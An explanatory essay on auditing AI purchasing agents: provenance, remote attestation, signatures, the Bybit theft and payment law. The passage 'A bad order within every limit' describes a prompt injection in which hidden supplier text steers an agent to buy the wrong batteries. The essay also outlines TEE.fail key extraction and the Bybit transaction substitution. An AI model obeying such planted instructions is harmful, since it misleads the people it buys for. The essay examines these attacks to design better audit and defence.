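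The credentials are also easy to lose. If the storekeeper sends the photograph through an app that recompresses it without supporting the standard, or a colleague takes a screenshot, the new file has no manifest. Watermarks and image fingerprints can sometimes lead back to the original manifest, but only if someone registered it and the viewer's software looks it up. imgkey's *Limitations of provenance* describes how an editing tool can strip the earlier manifests before a later tool adds its own, so that a viewer sees a valid credential that covers only the last edit.

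A missing manifest is therefore little evidence that a picture is fake, but the World Privacy Forum warns that the absence of C2PA metadata can itself lower trust in content. The supplier could dispute a genuine photograph of a half-empty box because a messaging app had removed its credentials. Software registries can avoid this problem by rejecting packages uploaded without provenance, but nobody can impose that rule on every photograph that might later matter in a dispute.

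### Measuring what a machine is running

Even perfect build provenance for version 4.1 of a purchasing agent wouldn't prove that this version placed a particular order. Keita and Homan make a similar point about research, where in-toto and Sigstore link software to the process that built it but don't link a result to the computation that produced it. A program that watches the agent could help, but they warn that a compromised operating system can give that program false readings.

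Remote attestation deals with this by putting the evidence in hardware. The chip's maker gives each chip a secret key and certifies the matching public key. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a running total, called the measurement, which the chip protects. For the purchasing agent, the calculation might be:

```
M1 = hash(0,  hash(firmware))
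M2 = hash(M1, hash(operating system))
M3 = hash(M2, hash(agent program))
M4 = hash(M3, hash(model file))
M5 = hash(M4, hash(instructions and caps))
```

If the vendor swapped in a cheaper model, M4 and M5 would both change. Software that loads later can add to the total but can't set it back to an earlier value.

A verifier, which could be the hospital's auditor or an outside service, then checks the machine:

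1. It sends the machine a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the random number together with M5.
3. The verifier uses the maker's certificate to confirm that a genuine chip signed them. The random number shows that the answer isn't an old recording.
4. It compares M5 with the value it expects for version 4.1, the right model and a $12,000 cap.

To connect the attestation to the battery order, the agent would create a signing key inside the protected part of the machine, and the chip would include the public key in the attestation it signs. If that key signed the 02:14 order, and the software never let the secret key leave the protected part, the auditor could conclude that the measured software had produced the order. Attestation could also protect Nelson's delegation receipts against a dishonest vendor, if the machine measures the instructions the model actually receives.

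Many agents don't run their own model. If the hospital's agent sends its questions to a model on another company's servers, the hospital's chip can measure only the program that sends them. The model company would have to attest its own machines and link that evidence to its replies.

In Kuehlewind and Birkholz's architecture for auditing agents, each record can carry or point to evidence of this kind. The architecture allows attestation of several strengths, from an agent's signed claims about itself to evidence from hardware, so an auditor needs to check which kind a record has. If hardware evidence is unavailable, they suggest recording its absence. A draft SLSA track for build environments is meant to detect tampering with their core components.

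### What the auditor has to assume

The auditor has to trust the chip's maker. If the maker's keys leaked, or it certified a key that wasn't in a real chip, someone could sign any measurement.

She must also assume that nobody has extracted the key from this chip. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. In some cases they recovered attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. An attacker with such keys could also fake the evidence that an AI model was running under the protection of Nvidia's hardware. The attack requires physical access to the server, which rules out most outsiders. But a vendor that hosts the agent on its own premises has that access, and it is the vendor's honesty that the hospital wants to check. Attestation is more convincing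 if the server belongs to a data-centre company with no stake in the hospital's purchases.

The measurement also has to cover everything that can affect the order. If the machine reads the caps from a database after it has started, someone could raise the $12,000 cap without changing M5. An attacker might also exploit a bug to take over the agent after the machine has measured it. A web page that the agent reads at 02:13 isn't measured, so a hidden instruction on the page could change the order while every value still matched. Even without such interference, the measurement shows which model and policy were running but not why they chose Supplier B.

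The auditor needs a trustworthy source for the expected hash, which changes with every update. If she gets it from the vendor, a match shows that the machine ran the software the vendor specified, not that the software does what the vendor promised. For the agent program, an independent party could build the published source code and check that the hash is the same. This is rarely practical for a large model, because retraining it would be expensive and would probably not produce an identical file. An outside assessor could instead test one model file and publish its hash with the results.

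Remote attestation alone doesn't identify anyone responsible for the battery order. The certificate leads back to the chip's maker, which vouches only for the chip. But the expected value and the caps can each be signed separately. If the vendor signs the expected value for version 4.1, it certifies that this is the software it released. If the machine measures the mandate that the manager signed on Monday, the attestation shows that the agent had loaded her caps, and her signature attributes them to her.

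## Whether a valid record shows that the person meant it

The manager's signature attributes the caps to her, but she may still say she never meant to buy these batteries. Surapani and colleagues distinguish two things a signed record might prove. Key-holder non-repudiation proves that whoever held a secret key produced a signature, and existing tools provide it reliably. Intent non-repudiation would prove that a person understood and intended the particular result, such as an order for 400 of item B-77. Surapani and colleagues call this an open problem for agents, because a model gets from the approved task to the final action by probabilistic reasoning that leaves no cryptographic record.

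The case against relying on signatures to show intent goes like this:

1. A valid signature proves only that someone used a key.
2. Using a key doesn't prove that the person understood what they were signing.
3. Approving a goal doesn't amount to approving every step that an agent takes towards it.
4. So no chain of signatures can prove that the person meant the final act.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since a thief's signature passes the same check as the owner's. Arbel and colleagues nonetheless expect outsiders to verify that an A-corp authorised a wire transfer by checking the signature on it, because they propose a law that would make every valid permission binding. Without such a law, the signature is only evidence of authority. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that current tools authenticate a container, such as a token or certificate, and not the model and instructions inside it.

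### The Bybit theft

The best evidence for the second premise is a theft in which the thieves didn't need to steal the human signers' keys. On 21 February 2025, they took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, put the loss at more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether.

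Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, a store that it used for reserves and not for daily withdrawals. At least three authorised people had to sign each transfer, and they did so through a website run by another company, Safe. The attack worked roughly as follows:

1. The attackers tricked a Safe developer and took over his computer. They then stole temporary keys to Safe's Amazon cloud account and worked during his normal hours to avoid notice, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*.
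2. They altered the code of Safe's website, which went on working normally except when Bybit was about to move money from its cold wallet.
3. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer, the altered code saved a copy of the details, substituted a different transaction and sent that one to the signer's wallet to sign.
4. The code then put the original details back, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer on the website.

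The substituted transaction replaced the program that controlled the cold wallet with one the attackers had written. The wallet's old program checked the signatures, which were valid, and carried out the change. The attackers could then take whatever they wanted from the wallet.

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that all the signers saw a screen "which showed the correct address and the URL", according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe's transaction security*. The security firm Sygnia initially found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own systems, as The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reported.

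So the second premise holds. Authorised people used genuine keys to sign away a large sum they meant to keep. But the signatures would have looked the same if the signers had been working with the thieves. The signers' story is credible because of other evidence, including a copy of the altered code that Sygnia found in their browsers' saved data. A company that wants to show later what its approvers saw should therefore keep a copy of the screen, or of the code that drew it, along with the signature.

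### Signing formats that show the meaning

Rivas and colleagues conclude that Bybit's signers "blind-signed", meaning they approved the messages without checking them carefully and trusted what Safe's website displayed. Blind signing is sometimes unavoidable, because a wallet may be unable to show a message in readable form.

EIP-712, a standard for messages on the Ethereum blockchain, is meant to help people see what they are signing. It divides a message into named fields that a wallet can display before the person signs. Ideally the fields appear on a hardware wallet, a separate device that holds the key and has its own screen, because malware on the signer's laptop can then change the website but not the device's display.

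The format would suit the battery order well, since a person can check a supplier, a product code, a quantity and a price at a glance. Bybit's substituted transaction was much harder to read. Its main fields, shortened here, were:

```
to         0x96221423681A...
value      0
data       0xa9059cbb...
operation  1
```

Every field is accurate. "Operation 1" makes the wallet run another program's code as if it were the wallet's own, and the "data" field contains a command for that code. EIP-712 can label the field but can't explain the command inside it. For that, the wallet would need a way to recognize and decode the command.

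Decoding the message might not have been enough either. The attackers had formatted their command as an ordinary transfer of zero tokens, so it could have looked harmless even when decoded. The unusual operation type was a better warning, but Bybit had deliberately approved a similar transaction in January. Showing signers what a message contains doesn't reliably show them what an unfamiliar program will do with it.

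Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler wallet, built only for ordinary transfers, so that every message would have been readable. They also suggest a separate service to check each transaction against fixed rules. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends checking each transaction on a second, secure computer and comparing its calculated hash byte by byte with the one on the hardware wallet. That would probably have exposed the substitution, although people who must compare 64 characters for every transfer may eventually stop looking closely.

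The hospital's mandate has an advantage over Bybit's transaction, because a screen can show everything it permits in plain words.

### A bad order within every limit

Bybit's signers were mistaken about what they signed, but the hospital's manager can understand everything she signs and still get an order she would have refused.

Suppose the technician asks for the longest-lasting of the three approved batteries, which is A-21. It lasts five years, while B-77 lasts two. But in hidden text on its product page, Supplier B tells shopping agents that A-21 is unsafe and that they should buy B-77. The agent reads the page at 02:13 and a minute later orders 400 of B-77 for $11,800. The item and the supplier are on the approved lists, the total is below the cap, and every signature is valid. AP2's limits cap the damage from such a trick but don't prevent the trick itself.

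The records accurately describe an order that Supplier B manipulated. Neither Liu and Yu's signed outputs nor Keita and Homan's form of non-repudiation would show why the agent chose B-77. Running the agent again wouldn't settle why, because it might choose differently. But if the hospital had saved the page as the agent read it, the hidden sentence would be strong evidence of what went wrong.

Whether the manager "meant" this order depends on what the word covers. She agreed in advance to accept any of three batteries, just as she might let a human buyer choose among them and accept a poor choice. In that sense she approved B-77, and the third premise is too strong. But she agreed to let the hospital's agent choose, and in effect the supplier chose. The premise is most convincing when someone else has taken over the discretion she gave the agent.

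### Narrowing the gap

Surapani and colleagues argue that more cryptography can't close the gap between a signature and an intention. They see two ways to close it: involving a person in consequential actions, or formally proving that an action must fall within the original instruction.

An easier step is to leave the agent less to decide. If the manager approves only A-21, from Supplier A, at $29.50, then approving the mandate is almost the same as approving the order. But she has then done most of the agent's work, and the purchase fails if Supplier A runs out. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a system that enforces signed limits in the protocol through which an agent acts, so the limits don't depend on the agent's prompt. The system is meant to fit existing European rules on delegation and signatures, but its evaluation is only planned so far. Even strict enforcement would not have stopped the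 order for B-77, which broke none of the limits.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a way to require and record a person's approval of the most important actions. The mandate lists the actions that need fresh approval, and the signed record of every action has two separate flags. For the 02:14 order they would be:

```
mb   yes   the agent is acting within its mandate
ha   no    a person approved this specific action
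```

This distinction prevents anyone from later presenting the manager's general permission as approval of a particular order. If the second flag is "yes", the record also contains the approver's own signature, which she makes with an ordinary passkey. But the passkey signs a hash, so she still depends on another screen to show her what the hash stands for, as Bybit's signers did. She might also approve too quickly to notice a problem. And the manager would have to know in advance which actions deserve her attention, but the order for B-77 looks like any other order for batteries.

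Formal proof works well for the parts of an instruction that a computer can check. Software can prove that $11,800 is less than $12,000, but it can prove that B-77 is the longest-lasting battery only if the instruction states that requirement precisely and the software has reliable battery-life data from someone other than Supplier B.

A person or program also has to translate the technician's request into that precise form. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) acknowledges that this step limits its own system, which ties each action to a structured statement of what the person wants. The system can detect a change to a payment's recipient made after it has accepted the statement. But if an earlier program misunderstood the request and named the wrong recipient, the system will enforce the mistake.

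### Why a court may not need proof of intent

A supplier suing over an unpaid invoice doesn't have to prove what the manager actually intended. Courts generally judge an agreement by what each side's words and conduct would mean to a reasonable person in the other's position. UNCITRAL's 1996 model law takes a similar approach to electronic messages. If a message is the sender's, the recipient may usually assume it is what the sender intended to send, unless the recipient knew or should have known of a transmission error.

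The argument against signatures is sound, but it matters less for assent than it first seems, because a buyer can also sign a paper order without reading it, and the law has never required proof that she read it. One difference is that a person signing on paper has the document itself in front of her, while a person signing digitally sees only what a screen displays.

Intention still matters in some parts of the law. Commenting on an English ruling about whether a name in a message counted as a signature, Financial Cryptography (2006) wrote that the technology "cannot and will not show intent". That is right about the technology, but courts can infer intention from the circumstances, as the Manchester judge did with the solicitor's email footer.

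A genuine signature also doesn't protect a supplier who obtained it by fraud. The hospital could argue that the hidden sentence was a lie told to win the order. A court would have to decide whether a supplier can deceive a hospital by deceiving its software, but it would be strange if the lie didn't count as fraud just because no person read it. In a country that has adopted article 8, the hospital could also argue that Supplier B knew the hospital didn't expect this order.

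None of this helps with certification, because a reasonable belief that the storekeeper counted the batteries won't put missing ones in the boxes.

### Who gains from an undeniable record

The party that wants to rely on a record has the most to gain from calling it undeniable. *The myth of non repudiation* (2012), on the Canadian legal website Slaw, attributes the term "non-repudiation" to some engineers and to the marketing staff of companies that sell electronic signatures. They claim that a person who appears to have signed a record won't be able to deny it. Another Slaw article calls non-repudiation "a dangerous term" that lawyers should take particular care to understand.

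In *non-repudiation*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Broiles (2001) complained that supporters of the idea couldn't agree on whether it belonged to contract law or the rules of evidence, or whether the signer could rebut any presumption it created. Broiles was answering someone who thought non-repudiation was a commercial concept linked to chargebacks, in which a bank takes a disputed card payment back from the merchant. Merchants have a stake in the question because they lose fewer chargebacks if customers can't deny their purchases.

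McCullagh and Caelli (2000) made the fullest early criticism in *Non-repudiation in the digital environment*. They argued that engineers had defined "non-repudiation" in a way that shifts the burden of proof. If someone denies an ink signature, the party relying on it must normally prove that it is genuine. Under the engineers' definition, once a digital signature passes its check, the key's owner must prove that she did not sign.

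A person whose secret key has been stolen may find it impossible to prove that she did not sign. McCullagh and Caelli described how a virus could copy the key from her computer, send it to a thief and then delete itself. They also noted that a witness to a paper signature watches the person sign, whereas someone checking a digital signature does so afterwards.

Article 13 of UNCITRAL's 1996 model law, one of the rules they criticised, is narrower than they suggested. They read it as putting the burden on the alleged signer, but a recipient who relies on a security procedure must have applied it properly, and the sender must have agreed to it beforehand. The protection ends once the sender has warned the recipient that the message is false and the recipient has had reasonable time to react. A hospital that negotiates such a term with a supplier has at least chosen the risk. Australia rejected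 the article anyway, and its 1999 law binds the apparent sender only if they sent or authorised the message.

McCullagh and Caelli accepted that the traditional rule had a problem too, since a supplier would struggle to prove who was at the hospital's keyboard. They proposed that people sign on computers that independent experts had evaluated, so that both sides could trust the signing process. A good hardware wallet provides some of this protection, but the Bybit theft shows that it can keep the key safe without making clear to its owner what she is signing. It also can't stop a manager from lending the device to her secretary.

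### What payment law accepts as proof

European payment law does not treat the record as conclusive. If a customer denies having authorised a payment, the EU's second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, requires her bank to show that it authenticated the payment, recorded it correctly and had no relevant technical fault. Even then, the recorded use of her card or banking app does not necessarily prove that she authorised the payment, or that she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The words "not necessarily" allow a court to find the record persuasive in a particular case. Businesses can agree with their banks to waive this rule, so the hospital would need to check its contract.

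The EU is replacing the directive. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation on payment services in the internal market* (2026) would move the rules on customers' and banks' rights and duties into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) explained in November that the Council had adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October, but that Parliament still had to vote and nothing was law yet. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* reports that the regulation would link refunds to whether the bank had monitored payments for fraud, and that most of it would apply 21 months after it enters into force. The current rule should therefore remain until well into 2028.

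The directive would probably not help the hospital with the B-77 batteries, even if it applied in full, because it protects people from unauthorised payments, not from bad purchases. The manager had consented to payments of up to $12,000 to any of three suppliers, and this was one of those payments.

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act also requires the bank to prove that a disputed electronic transfer from a consumer's account was authorised. A separate statute puts a similar burden on credit card issuers and generally caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50.

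But the rule on bank transfers has an exception that could matter a lot for agents. If a consumer gives another person her card or password, she is generally responsible for the transfers that person makes, even if they exceed what she allowed, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Suppose she gives her banking password to a company whose agent shops for her, with a $50 spending limit, and the agent spends $500. If a court treats the company as the person she gave access to, she may have to bear the loss. She would have a better argument if her bank had received a signed $50 limit before the payment and ignored it.
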